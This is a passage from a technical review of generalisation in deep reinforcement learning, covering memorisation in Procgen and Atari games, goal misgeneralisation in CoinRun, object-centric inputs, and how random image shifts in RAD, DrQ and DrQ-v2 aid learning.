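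Sticky actions make a fixed sequence likely to fail because each change of action adds another chance of error. On the small grid, the route right, up, right, right, right, down changes direction three times. Repeating the previous action matters only where the route changes direction, so an agent that follows the list reaches the goal with probability $0.75^3$, or about 42 per cent. In a game that needs 100 well-timed changes, the probability is about 3 in 10 trillion. This is why sticky actions badly hurt the Brute, which replays its best run. In *Space Invaders* its average score fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's went from 673 to 687.

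An agent that stores an action for each state has no such problem. A slip takes it to a neighbouring state, where it has probably been before. Agents such as PPO and A3C sample actions from their policy, so they stray from their usual route during training. If an agent departs from its preferred action 5 per cent of the time on a 12-step route, it strays at least once in 46 per cent of its episodes. Over 10,000 episodes on the same level, it makes each likely mistake many times and learns the right response. DQN gets similar practice from the random actions it takes to explore.

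Zhang and colleagues call the result a "soft" lookup table and illustrate it with an agent trained on only 10 tunnel mazes. In one of those mazes, a stickiness of 0.25 knocked the agent off its route several times, but it found its way back each time and collected everything of value. It succeeded even at a stickiness of 0.99, because the action it had chosen one step earlier was usually still a good one. In an unseen maze, the same agent picked up one nearby object and then stayed in its starting corner until time ran out.

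Random starting points are a harder test. When the researchers moved this agent's starting point in a training maze, it got stuck in a corner for all 200 steps, though they chose this example by hand. Random starts revealed little in the empty rooms, where agents trained on 10 mazes still scored well in those mazes but did badly in new ones. Perhaps this is because few cells in a small open room are far from a route the agent already knows. Random starts also can't detect memorisation in the agent that had learned to navigate but had memorised the rewards.

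Using sticky actions or random starts during training didn't prevent memorisation either. In the empty rooms, both raised scores on unseen mazes a little, but the agents could still learn random rewards almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate test levels even when the game itself is random.

### Regularisation and larger networks

Cobbe and colleagues tried several standard remedies from image recognition on a fixed set of 500 *CoinRun* training levels. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout both narrowed the gap noticeably, though dropout helped less. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using their average and spread, also helped significantly. Combining weight decay, batch normalisation and an augmentation that covers parts of the image with coloured rectangles worked only slightly better than using one of them alone. The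 researchers suspect that all three address similar causes.

Extra randomness helped more than any of these. One version replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, and another gave the agent a larger bonus during training for keeping its action probabilities spread out. These agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as most of the others, so the comparison isn't entirely even. The result is consistent with the maze results, where randomness improved scores on unseen levels but the agents could still memorise.

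Larger networks often did better on unseen levels, even though they can memorise more. On *CoinRun* with 500 training levels, Impala-CNN solved about ten percentage points more unseen levels than the small network, and a still larger version did better again. With only 100 training levels, Impala-CNN and the small network did equally well. On Procgen, widening Impala-CNN improved scores on unseen levels, while the small network almost completely failed to train. In the maze experiments, larger convolutional networks were better at memorising 10,000 mazes with random rewards, raising the training score from 1.2 to 1.6. They also did better on unseen mazes after training on 100 ordinary ones, raising the score from 1.2 to 1.4.

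### Training on many levels in 2025 and 2026

Procgen's small training sets are still used. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), agents train on the first 200 easy levels of each game and are tested on an unlimited supply of other levels.

Arimura, Li and Togelius used far larger sets of levels in *Stack more levels* (November 2026), training PPO agents on up to 50,000 generated *Super Mario Bros.* levels and testing them on 1,000 others. They rewarded three styles of play. Runners earned points only for progress and finishing, killers also for defeating enemies, and collectors also for coins and power-ups. The table shows the percentage of unseen levels the agents won.

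| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

These figures count a level as won if the agent finished it in any of ten attempts. If all levels were equally hard, an agent that won 18 per cent of single attempts would reach about 86 per cent by this measure. The table may therefore make the agents look more reliable than they are. Arimura and colleagues give no scores on the training levels, so nobody can calculate a gap. They also trained every agent for the same number of steps, so those with larger training sets had less practice on each level. They think this may be why the killer did worse with 50,000 levels than with 10,000.

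With enough levels, memorisation stops being the main obstacle. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained agents on millions of generated physics puzzles in the Kinetix environment. With the usual settings, performance stopped improving after less than ten billion steps and later declined. The agent rarely met the same puzzle twice, so overfitting to a small set could hardly explain this. The researchers found that each update changed the policy too much based on too little data. When they ran more than a million copies of the environment at once, performance kept rising up to a trillion steps. They measured performance on a fixed random sample of puzzles from the training generator, so the result doesn't show how well the agents would handle a different kind of puzzle.

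### What a gap reveals

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, September 2026) compared PPO agents with random play on the same levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual budget, so their scores are not the best that PPO can reach. Keshari tested each agent both by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities, as in training, and by always taking the most probable action. The table shows five of the eight games.

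| Game | Random play, unseen levels | Agent, drawn actions | Agent, most probable action | Gap with drawn actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starpilot* | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| *Fruitbot* | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| *Coinrun* | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| *Miner* | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| *Heist* | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

*Heist*, in which the agent has to find keys and open locks in a maze to steal a gem, is the clearest case of failed transfer. After 25 million steps, the agents averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. The reward for each level is either 10 or 0, so they solved 69 per cent of the training levels but only 30 per cent of the unseen ones. Random play solved about 32 per cent of the unseen levels, which means the agents' training didn't measurably help them there. Random play scored slightly higher on the training levels than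 on the unseen ones, averaging 3.54, so a small part of the agents' 3.94-point gap may come from the training levels being easier.

Keshari's agents had almost no gap in *Coinrun* because they had not yet learned much. They scored only 5.72 out of 10 on unseen levels and hardly more on the training levels, while an agent that Cobbe and colleagues trained without letting it see the screen scored 5. The small gap in Keshari's agents therefore means something quite different from the one that Cobbe and colleagues found after training on 16,000 levels.

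Test scores also depend on how the agent chooses its actions. In *Miner*, the same network scored five times as much as random play when it sampled actions from its predicted probabilities, but about half as much as random play when it always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action can keep repeating a failing move, while some randomness would eventually free it. Ghosh and colleagues described the same failure in mazes. It can produce a low score on new levels even if the agent has memorised no layout. Keshari examined the published code of eleven projects that test Procgen agents on separate levels. All of them sampled actions for their policy-gradient agents, but nine had no explicit setting for this in the test code.

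A large gap shows that something failed to transfer, but not whether the agent had memorised positions, routes, whole layouts or the value of particular objects. An agent with a small gap can also be relying on a shortcut. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level in *CoinRun*, for example, agents often ran past it to the end.

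## Moving things in a trained agent's world

A generated test level differs from the training levels in many ways at once, so researchers can't tell from a low score what the agent had learned to rely on. They can find out more by training an agent in the normal game, changing one thing in the game, and testing the agent without further training.

Suppose a game has one ladder, always in column 20, and the tester moves it to column 60. An agent that looks for the ladder walks to column 60, while one that has memorised its position walks to column 20 and tries to climb there. A third agent fails because the image is unfamiliar, and wanders. Many published tests report only the score, which may be zero for both of the last two agents, although only the walk to column 20 is direct evidence of a memorised position.

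### A coin that is no longer at the end

The best-known test of where the agent goes is the *CoinRun* experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right end, so running right, reaching the end and touching the coin all earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin at a random place in new levels, agents often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies.

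Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the intended goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would have failed differently, because it would have lost its skills too. Adding more training levels of the same kind closes the ordinary generalisation gap in *CoinRun*, but it cannot train the agent to pursue the coin, because the coin is at the end of every one of those levels.

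The researchers also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Agents ran past the coin less often as this share grew, and even a few per cent made a clear difference. This is a little surprising, because the effect on the training score must be small. If the coin is out of place in 2 per cent of levels, and an agent that ignores it still bumps into it in half of those, that agent averages 9.9 points at 10 points per coin, while a perfect agent averages 10. Nobody would notice that difference between two training runs. But each missed coin gives the learner an example of running to the end and earning nothing, which never happens when the coin is always at the end.

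The agents might have been looking for the wall at the end of the level or just running right, and moving the coin doesn't show which. Testing them on a level that ends on the left would. They can't have memorised a place on the screen, because *CoinRun* keeps the agent at the centre of the picture.

### A clock in the picture

In *CoinRun* the tester changed the world. A change to the picture alone can also expose what an agent relies on. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where the underlying state, the effects of actions and the rewards are the same in every level, and only the display differs. They write the observation as

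$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the true state and $f(s)$ is the part of the picture that matters in every level. $g_\theta(s)$ is the part that depends on the level $\theta$, such as the background, and $h$ combines the two into an image. An agent overfits to the observation when it bases its actions on $g_\theta(s)$ because this part happens to predict the right action in the training levels.

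In their example, from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, they computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the scoreboard timer, clouds and other background objects, all of which change as Sonic advances through the level.

A network without memory can't count its steps, but the timer in the picture lets it behave almost like the sequence agent on the small grid. On a single level, played much the same way each time, the timer may predict the next jump about as well as the terrain does. A saliency map can't confirm that the network uses the timer this way, because it shows which pixels influence the output but not what the network uses them for. Stopping the timer, or setting it ten seconds fast, would be a better test.

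### Pong with a lazy opponent

Atari games are harder to alter than *CoinRun*, because researchers run the original programs in an emulator and don't have readable source code. The earliest tests used variants that the games' designers had provided through mode and difficulty switches. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these variants in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* and found that agents often overfitted to the one they had trained on.

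HackAtari, a tool from 2024, overwrites values in the emulated console's memory while the game runs. It can recolour objects, remove enemies or change how they behave. It can also change positions and layouts, from moving the shields in *Space Invaders* by one or three pixels to giving *Ms. Pac-Man* a new maze. In 2025 the same researchers compared agents with people on such variations, many of which make the game easier. Agents trained with IMPALA, the algorithm for which Impala-CNN was designed, lost more than half their performance on 10 of 15 games, while most people maintained or improved their scores. But people also did worse in the new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze, so an agent's lower score there is weak evidence of memorisation.

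*Pong* is the clearest example of what can go wrong. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the final score runs from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21. The computer's paddle follows the ball, so its height on the screen roughly matches the ball's. An agent can therefore play well by watching that paddle and hardly looking at the ball.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested this with two HackAtari variations. In one, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. In the other, the opponent is invisible. They trained PPO agents on the normal game with six kinds of input: the usual greyscale picture, four kinds of simplified picture, and a list of the objects' positions and other properties. The simplified kinds were the objects on a blank background, white boxes in place of the objects,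 boxes coloured by type, and a separate picture for each type. The table shows average scores, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the games.

| Input | Normal game | Lazy opponent | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale picture | 21.00 | −4.38 | not given |
| Objects on a blank background | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| White boxes | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Boxes coloured by type | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
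| One picture per type | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 |
| List of object properties | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

All six agents were perfect in the normal game. Against a lazy opponent, which is if anything easier to beat, the agent that received a list of objects lost every point. This casts some doubt on the idea that agents generalise once somebody has picked out the objects for them. In the 2025 comparison with people, however, object-centred agents adapted better than agents that play from pixels, though not as well as the people. Whether picking out the objects helps an agent generalise evidently depends on the game and on how the agent receives them.

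Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional filters favour the ball because they respond to things that are close together, and the ball bounces off the agent's paddle. In a list, the opponent's height and the ball's height are just two numbers, and neither is a more natural choice, which is the same ambiguity as in the corridor. But the greyscale agent also had convolutional filters and still lost, so the filters can't be the whole explanation, and removing the background must have helped too.

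### Flying along an invisible river

Hiding the background can remove information that matters in the game. In *River Raid* the agent flies a jet along a river, and touching the bank destroys it. The simplified pictures show objects such as ships and fuel depots but not the river. Agents given these pictures still scored about 8,000 points, as many as the agent that could see the banks.

The researchers then tested all of them on a river with a different, straighter layout.

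| Input | Normal river | Changed river | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale picture | 7,849 | 6,689 | 15% |
| Objects on a blank background | 7,939 | 2,904 | 63% |
| White boxes | 8,077 | 2,705 | 67% |
| Boxes coloured by type | 8,160 | 2,833 | 65% |
| One picture per type | 7,954 | 2,932 | 63% |

The agent that could see the river may not have got worse, since the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap. The others lost about two thirds of their points. They could not see the banks, so they must have learned where it was safe to fly by crashing. Blüml and colleagues also conclude that an agent can learn the river's layout by playing.

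This is some of the best evidence in any Atari game that agents store a layout, because it rules out the possibility that they were responding to the banks. It doesn't show how they stored it. They could have linked each group of ships and depots to a safe path, like the layout agent on the small grid, or learned a rough rule such as "stay in the columns where ships appear". These agents had to rely on memory because they couldn't see the banks, and the greyscale agent's small loss suggests that an agent that can see them relies on memory much less.

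The same thing probably happens in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where removing the maze walls from the picture didn't hurt performance either. Without the walls, the agent with one picture per type averaged 7,188 points and the greyscale agent 3,174. Such an agent would presumably do very badly in a new maze.

Blüml and colleagues found that, across the games tested, simplified pictures protected agents well against changes of colour but much less against changes in how objects behave. In *Freeway*, for example, where a chicken crosses a busy road, altering the traffic caused a large drop in performance. *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, a later paper by the same group (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on the version with one picture per object type, called object channels. These substantially improved robustness to changes the agent hadn't trained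 on, and adding them to the ordinary picture also worked better than using the picture alone. Object channels remove colour and texture as possible shortcuts, but they keep every object at its original place on the screen, so the agent can still rely on absolute position.

### One network, two ways of giving positions

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) made it easier to judge whether absolute position itself does harm by comparing two agents that differed only in whether they received it. Both agents played 13 Atari games and processed a list of objects with the same transformer, a network that uses self-attention to relate the items of a set to each other. One agent got each object's position and velocity measured from a fixed corner of the screen. For the other, the program first subtracted the position and velocity of an anchor object,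 usually the figure that the agent controls.

In *Asterix*, for instance, the player runs along several platforms and collects objects such as cauldrons. If coordinates are relative to the player, a cauldron five places to the right gives the same input on every platform, whereas absolute coordinates give a different input on each.

On HackAtari's variations, the agent given absolute coordinates lost 30 per cent of its score, while the agent given relative coordinates lost 4 per cent. Both had the same network, settings and amount of training, so the coordinates must be responsible for the difference. Colour changes probably contribute little to either loss, because the program reads the objects from the game's memory and gives the agents their type, position and velocity.

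Relative coordinates also helped in the unmodified games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score, the agent with relative coordinates averaged 1.10, the one with absolute coordinates 0.54, and a PPO agent that played from pixels 0.69. With a simpler, fully connected network, switching from absolute to relative coordinates raised the average from 0.62 to 0.77. So absolute coordinates hurt an agent both during training, when it has to learn the same response separately for each part of the screen, and later, when something moves.

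The agent with relative coordinates could still memorise positions. Most of these games have fixed objects, which Derstroff and colleagues point out can serve as landmarks. The corner cell in Zhao's grid could similarly reveal the agent's position. The 4 per cent therefore reflects what was easy for the network to learn rather than what its input made possible.

They also shifted whole scenes by random amounts, which leaves all the relations between objects intact. In *Alien*, a maze game, the score of the PPO agent that played from pixels fell 83 per cent, from 1,644 points to 277. The test is more informative about the pixel agent because the shift does not change relative coordinates. After the shift, the pixel agent's fully connected layer processes each corridor with weights trained on a different corridor.

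The method requires an anchor that is always present and relevant to the decision. In table football, where the agent controls eleven figures at once, the researchers used the ball.

### Moving the ladders

HackAtari can only change what a game keeps in its working memory. In *Kangaroo*, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her child, the ladders' positions are fixed in the program, so HackAtari can't move them. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) got round this in *JAXtari* by rewriting more than 45 Atari games in Python. Anyone can now edit the source code, and thousands of copies of a game can run at once on a graphics processor, so an agent can finish 100 million steps of training from pixels in under an hour.

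The rewritten games may differ from the originals in small details of timing or collisions. This matters little for the tests here, since the agents both train and play in the rewritten version. And the games come with many ready-made modifications, some of which make natural pairs, where one moves an object and the other changes only how it looks:

| Game | Changes a position | Changes only the appearance |
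|---|---|---|
| *Kangaroo* | Ladders mirrored left to right, or centred | Ladders drawn as ropes or chains |
| *Frostbite* | Igloo on the left side of the screen | Igloo coloured white |
| *Pong* | A paddle shifted sideways | The agent's paddle coloured red |
| *Skiing* | Flags at random horizontal positions | Flags coloured green |

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games for 10 million steps, with three agents per game, and then tested them on the modified games. To allow for modifications that make a game easier or harder, they compare the agent with random play in both versions:

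$$PC = \frac{L_{\text{mod}} - L_{\text{org}}}{|L_{\text{org}}|}$$

Here $L$ is the agent's lead, its score minus the score of random play, in the modified or the original game. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 in the original game, where random play scores 200, and 600 in the modified game. If random play still scores 200, the agent's lead shrinks from 800 to 400, so the performance change is −0.5. If the modification makes the game easier and random play scores 400, the lead shrinks to 200 and the change is −0.75. Derstroff and colleagues subtract the lowest possible score instead. If that is 0, their measure gives a loss of 40 per cent in both cases, so percentages from the two papers can't be compared.

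Agents performed worse in most combinations of game and modification, even when the modification simplified the game. In several games, changing only the appearance was enough to make an agent that played from pixels fail. The overall figures combine changes of position with changes of colour, speed and reward, so they show that the agents are brittle but not how much of that brittleness is due to position.

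Two details of the set-up may have made the drops larger. The agents trained without sticky actions, so there was little to discourage them from learning a fixed routine. In the tests they always took their most probable action, and Keshari's *Miner* results show that this can work very badly in an unfamiliar level. Running the same tests with sampled actions would show how much of each drop comes from agents getting stuck.

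An agent's score can also stay the same after an object is moved because the agent never used that object. In *Kangaroo*, agents can collect points by punching monkeys on the first floor instead of climbing. Such an agent would score the same if the tester moved every ladder, which could be mistaken for a good understanding of ladders. Testers have to check that the agent used the object before interpreting the result.

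### Robot arms that reach for the old place

Similar tests have also been used in robotics. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated household tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings. Policies' success rates, above 90 per cent in the standard tasks, fell to as low as zero. Some policies repeated the same grasping motion even when the target object had been replaced with an unrelated one.

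These policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, without any reward, whereas all the agents in the game tests above learned by reinforcement. So nothing peculiar to reinforcement learning can explain these policies' failures. The more likely cause, which both kinds of training share, is that the network saw the same few arrangements repeatedly and nothing in training required it to distinguish the object from the place where it always stood.

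### Unfamiliar picture or memorised place?

For nearly all the tests that report only scores, a sceptic can object that the score may collapse even if the agent never stored where anything was. Moving an object produces a picture that the network has never seen, and networks often behave erratically on unfamiliar input. The third agent in the ladder example, which wanders about, illustrates this.

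To show that a changed game isn't harder, researchers usually point out that agents fail on simplified games too, and that people cope with the changes. Both points are good evidence. Blüml and colleagues cite a further control from earlier work with HackAtari, in which agents trained directly on the variations scored as well as agents do in the original games. The variations are therefore learnable, and the failure must come from what the agent learned in the original game.

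None of this answers the sceptic, however, because an easier game can still look unfamiliar to the agent. People already know what ladders and balls are, so their success shows only that the picture contains enough information for someone with that knowledge. An agent that had memorised positions and one that simply could not handle unfamiliar pictures would both fail where people succeed.

The paired modifications in the table could separate the two explanations. If an agent copes with ladders drawn as ropes but fails when the ladders move, unfamiliarity in general is unlikely to be the cause. If it fails in both cases, we learn very little about position. Moving a ladder may also change more pixels than redrawing it, so a fair comparison would need changes of similar size.

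Watching the agent gives even better evidence. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level, or a robot arm that closes its gripper on the old spot, is doing something competent in the wrong place, which general confusion is unlikely to produce. The *River Raid* result is strong for a different reason. The agents couldn't see the banks, so moving them added nothing unfamiliar to the picture, though the ships and depots may also have been arranged differently.

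Sometimes an agent passes over an object because it can't see it. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents in a maze learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They mostly went for the gem, as if they had learned to look for yellow things. Researchers who later worked with the same maze noticed that shrinking the image for the network made the line disappear about half the time, and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The same problem can arise when someone moves a small object in an Atari game, because the usual preprocessing shrinks 160 columns of pixels to 84. Moving a *Space Invaders* shield by one pixel shifts it by about half a pixel in the network's input, which may blur its edge more than it moves it.

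## Random image shifts: how they work and why they speed up learning

Random image shifts have been standard in pixel-based reinforcement learning since about 2020, mainly because they help an agent learn its training task from much less experience. They also seem an obvious remedy for the failures that pixel-based agents often have when something moves. Researchers still disagree about why shifts speed up learning, but the best-supported explanations have little to do with objects appearing in new places.

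### Pad, then crop

The usual input is a stack of three consecutive colour frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The program pads every frame by 4 pixels on each side, repeating the pixels at the edge, and then cuts an 84 by 84 window out of the resulting 92 by 92 image at a random place:

```
function random_shift(frames, pad):
    dx = random whole number from 0 to 2 * pad
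    dy = random whole number from 0 to 2 * pad
    for each frame in frames:
        padded = frame with its edge pixels repeated pad times on each side
        frame = the 84 by 84 window of padded that starts at (dx, dy)
    return frames
```

Padding each side by 4 pixels gives 9 × 9, or 81, possible windows. One leaves the picture where it was, and the others shift it by up to 4 pixels horizontally, vertically or both.

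All frames in a stack must have the same offset. Otherwise the shifts would look like movement, and the network would estimate objects' speeds incorrectly.

Cropping a larger rendering differs slightly from padding an image and then cropping it. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, had the simulator draw images of 100 by 100 pixels and cut out random windows of 84 by 84. Every window contains only rendered pixels, but it always loses 16 rows and 16 columns of the rendering. With padding, a window loses at most 4 rows and 4 columns, and copied pixels replace them.

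Cropping both moves the picture and hides part of it, so Laskin and colleagues tested the two separately. Hiding a random part of the border without moving anything had little effect. The benefit came from placing the whole image at a random position in a larger black frame, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues had done with the jumping game. In some tasks, a frame only two pixels wider and taller than the image was enough.

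### From RAD to DrQ-v2

Laskin and colleagues' method, RAD, changes only the images that the learning algorithm trains on. In most of their experiments with simulated robots, that algorithm was SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns from a replay buffer and rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. The buffer stores the original images. Each time SAC draws a batch of transitions, RAD shifts each stack of frames in the batch by a new random offset, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice.

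Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, introduced the version with padding at about the same time. Their method, DrQ (data-regularized Q), also averages over several shifts. Write $f(s,\nu)$ for the state $s$ shifted by the offset $\nu$. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, the target is an average over $K$ shifted copies of the next state:

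$$y = r + \gamma \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(f(s',\nu'_k),\,a'_k\big)$$

Here $a'_k$ is an action that the current policy chooses in the $k$-th copy. DrQ then compares this one target with the critic's predictions for $M$ shifted copies of the current state:

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(Q\big(f(s,\nu_m),\,a\big) - y\Big)^2$$

DrQ draws the offsets for $s$ and $s'$ independently. As with coordinates, this does not harm value learning. Kostrikov and colleagues used $K = M = 2$ for robot control. They note that with $K = M = 1$, DrQ is the same as RAD except for the settings and the type of augmentation. The agent sees unshifted images when it acts.

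Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the critic values two shifted copies of the next state at 50 and 54. The target uses their average, so it is 1 + 0.99 × 52, or 52.48. A single copy would have given 50.5 or 54.46. If the critic predicts 49 and 55 for two copies of the current state, the average squared error is 9.23. The variance between the two predictions accounts for 9 of this, and the error of their average accounts for only 0.23. Training on this transition therefore mainly pulls the two predictions together.

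DrQ-v2, by Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*, goes back to one shift per image. After the shift it averages each pixel with its neighbours, which the researchers found to help across the board. The rest of the algorithm changed more. DrQ-v2 replaces SAC with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), whose policy outputs a single action, to which the program adds random noise for exploration. It also counts three real rewards before relying on the critic's estimate:

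$$y = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \min_{k=1,2} Q_k\big(f(s_{t+3},\nu'),\,a_{t+3}\big)$$

The agent has two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counteract a tendency to overestimate. The convolutional layers, known as the encoder, learn only from the critics' errors. The actor uses the encoder's features but doesn't change them.

### Scores on the DeepMind Control Suite

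Researchers measured the gains mostly on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks in which simulated bodies balance, reach, walk or run. An episode has 1,000 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, so the maximum score is 1,000. The table shows average scores over ten runs after 100,000 and 500,000 steps. The DrQ scores come from Kostrikov and colleagues and the others from Laskin and colleagues.

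| Task | SAC from pixels, no shifts | RAD | DrQ | SAC from the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 224 / 192 | 856 / 947 | 901 / 938 | 811 / 923 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 200 / 419 | 828 / 863 | 759 / 868 | 835 / 848 |
| Reacher Easy | 136 / 145 | 826 / 955 | 601 / 942 | 746 / 923 |
| Cheetah Run | 130 / 197 | 447 / 728 | 344 / 660 | 616 / 795 |
| Walker Walk | 127 / 42 | 504 / 918 | 612 / 921 | 891 / 948 |
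| Ball in Cup Catch | 97 / 312 | 840 / 974 | 913 / 963 | 746 / 974 |
| Average | 152 / 218 | 717 / 898 | 688 / 882 | 774 / 902 |

After 500,000 steps, RAD scored about four times as much as SAC without augmentation and almost matched an agent that received joint positions and velocities directly. The differences between RAD and DrQ are too small and too noisy to rank them. In Reacher Easy after 100,000 steps, for example, DrQ's standard deviation was 213 points.

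Kostrikov and colleagues also trained SAC with five encoders of between 220,000 and 2.4 million parameters. The larger encoders did worse without shifts, but adding shifts improved all five and made them perform about equally well. The researchers call the problem overfitting. The network fitted a small store of recorded transitions too closely and then performed badly in the same environment that the transitions came from. Because there was only one environment, this overfitting could not show up as a gap between training and test levels.

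DrQ-v2 extended these results to harder tasks, training for 1, 3 or 30 million steps depending on difficulty. It was the first algorithm without a learned model of the environment to make a simulated humanoid walk from pixels alone, after about 86 hours of training on one graphics processor. The shifts don't explain this advance, since DrQ uses them too. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (Cetin, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores on the three humanoid tasks of 5 points for DrQ and 478 for DrQ-v2. On twelve tasks of medium difficulty, SAC without shifts averaged 64 points, DrQ 300 and DrQ-v2 671.

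### What pixel-based agents use now

In *V-Simba* (August 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues called DrQ-v2 the de facto standard for learning from images. Their agent keeps the random shifts but goes back to SAC and uses a new network with many more normalisation layers, which keep the size of the features under control. With the same settings for all 29 tasks, it matched or beat the leading alternatives, and it was smaller and faster to train than DrQ-v2. Its encoder still ends by flattening the feature maps into a list of 800 numbers, so the layers that follow can have separate weights for each place in the image.

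Shifts also appear in some agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) uses padding and cropping as its mild augmentation and blends in unrelated photographs as a stronger one. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) uses no augmentation.

Work on real robots often uses more specific disturbances. Sun, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Now You See That*, trained a humanoid in simulation to climb stairs and cross gaps using a depth camera. They cropped every image identically and simulated the faults of real sensors, such as holes, noise and dead pixels. They also varied the simulated camera's position by up to 5 centimetres and its angle by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) along each axis. This also shifts the image, but for a clear practical reason, since the policy must tolerate small differences between where the real and simulated cameras are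 mounted.

### A picture that never shifts

No such reason applies to the DeepMind tasks. Cetin and colleagues point out that the camera stays fixed relative to the agent, so a running cheetah remains in the same part of the picture however far it runs. Individual objects can still move within the picture. In Reacher, for instance, the target appears in a new place each episode. But the augmentation imitates only a shift of the whole picture, which never happens in these tasks, so an agent could always rely on absolute screen position without doing any worse.

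To find out when the shifts matter, Cetin and colleagues trained DrQ-v2 on Cheetah Run and switched the shifts off after 500,000 steps. The agents kept learning and did slightly better than agents that had shifts throughout, while agents that never had shifts failed to make consistent progress. In two further tests, the researchers switched the shifts off after 200,000 steps on Cheetah Run and after 500,000 on Quadruped Walk. These agents did nearly as well as agents that had shifts throughout, so the slight gain in the first test may not be general. With five runs per condition, it could also be chance.

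Switching off the shifts doesn't by itself rule out generalisation over position, because the network might have become insensitive to shifts during the first 500,000 steps and stayed that way. A separate experiment makes this explanation less plausible. Cetin and colleagues trained a network to imitate 500,000 steps of expert play on Cheetah Run without shifting any images, and it performed as well as the expert. So a convolutional network can learn this task from unshifted images if the answers it learns from are reliable. In reinforcement learning, the early answers are unreliable because they come largely from the network itself.

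### A critic that fits its own errors

A critic's target is the reward plus the discounted value that the critic itself assigns to the next state. At the start of training those values are random, and an agent that can't yet run earns almost no reward. Suppose the cheetah is lying on the ground in two nearly identical pictures and earns nothing in either. An untrained critic might value the next states at 0.3 and −0.4. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the targets are 0.297 and −0.396, although the true values are almost the same. A flexible encoder can fit both targets by using some small difference between the two pictures, which makes the loss very low without teaching the critic anything about running.

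Cetin and colleagues call this catastrophic self-overfitting. They studied it on 15,000 transitions recorded from an agent acting at random on Cheetah Run. The agent's best episode scored only 10.8. They trained a critic on this fixed data, then trained an actor to choose the actions the critic rated highest. Shifting the images helped only while the critic was learning. It had no apparent effect when used only for exploration or only for training the actor.

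| Critic trained with | Final critic loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted images | 0.021 | 86.5 |
| Unshifted images | 0.0021 | 9.2 |
| True state instead of images | 0.012 | 79.1 |
| Unshifted images, random encoder, frozen | 0.023 | 43.6 |
| Unshifted images, encoder from the agent with shifts, frozen | 0.012 | 77.6 |
| Unshifted images, rewards rescaled | 18.616 | 38.6 |
| Unshifted images, ten real rewards per target | 0.003 | 36.5 |

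Without shifts, the critic's loss was ten times lower and the agent's score nine times lower. The critic's predictions matched its own targets almost perfectly from the start but correlated more weakly with the returns the agent actually received. Even a frozen encoder with random weights did much better than a trained one. Rescaling the rewards or including more of them in the target also helped, presumably because the target then contained more real information. (The loss with rescaled rewards isn't comparable with the others because its targets are on a different scale.) Cetin and colleagues conclude that the failure needs three things at once: a critic that learns only from its own bootstrapped targets, an unregularised convolutional encoder, and weak or rare rewards early on.

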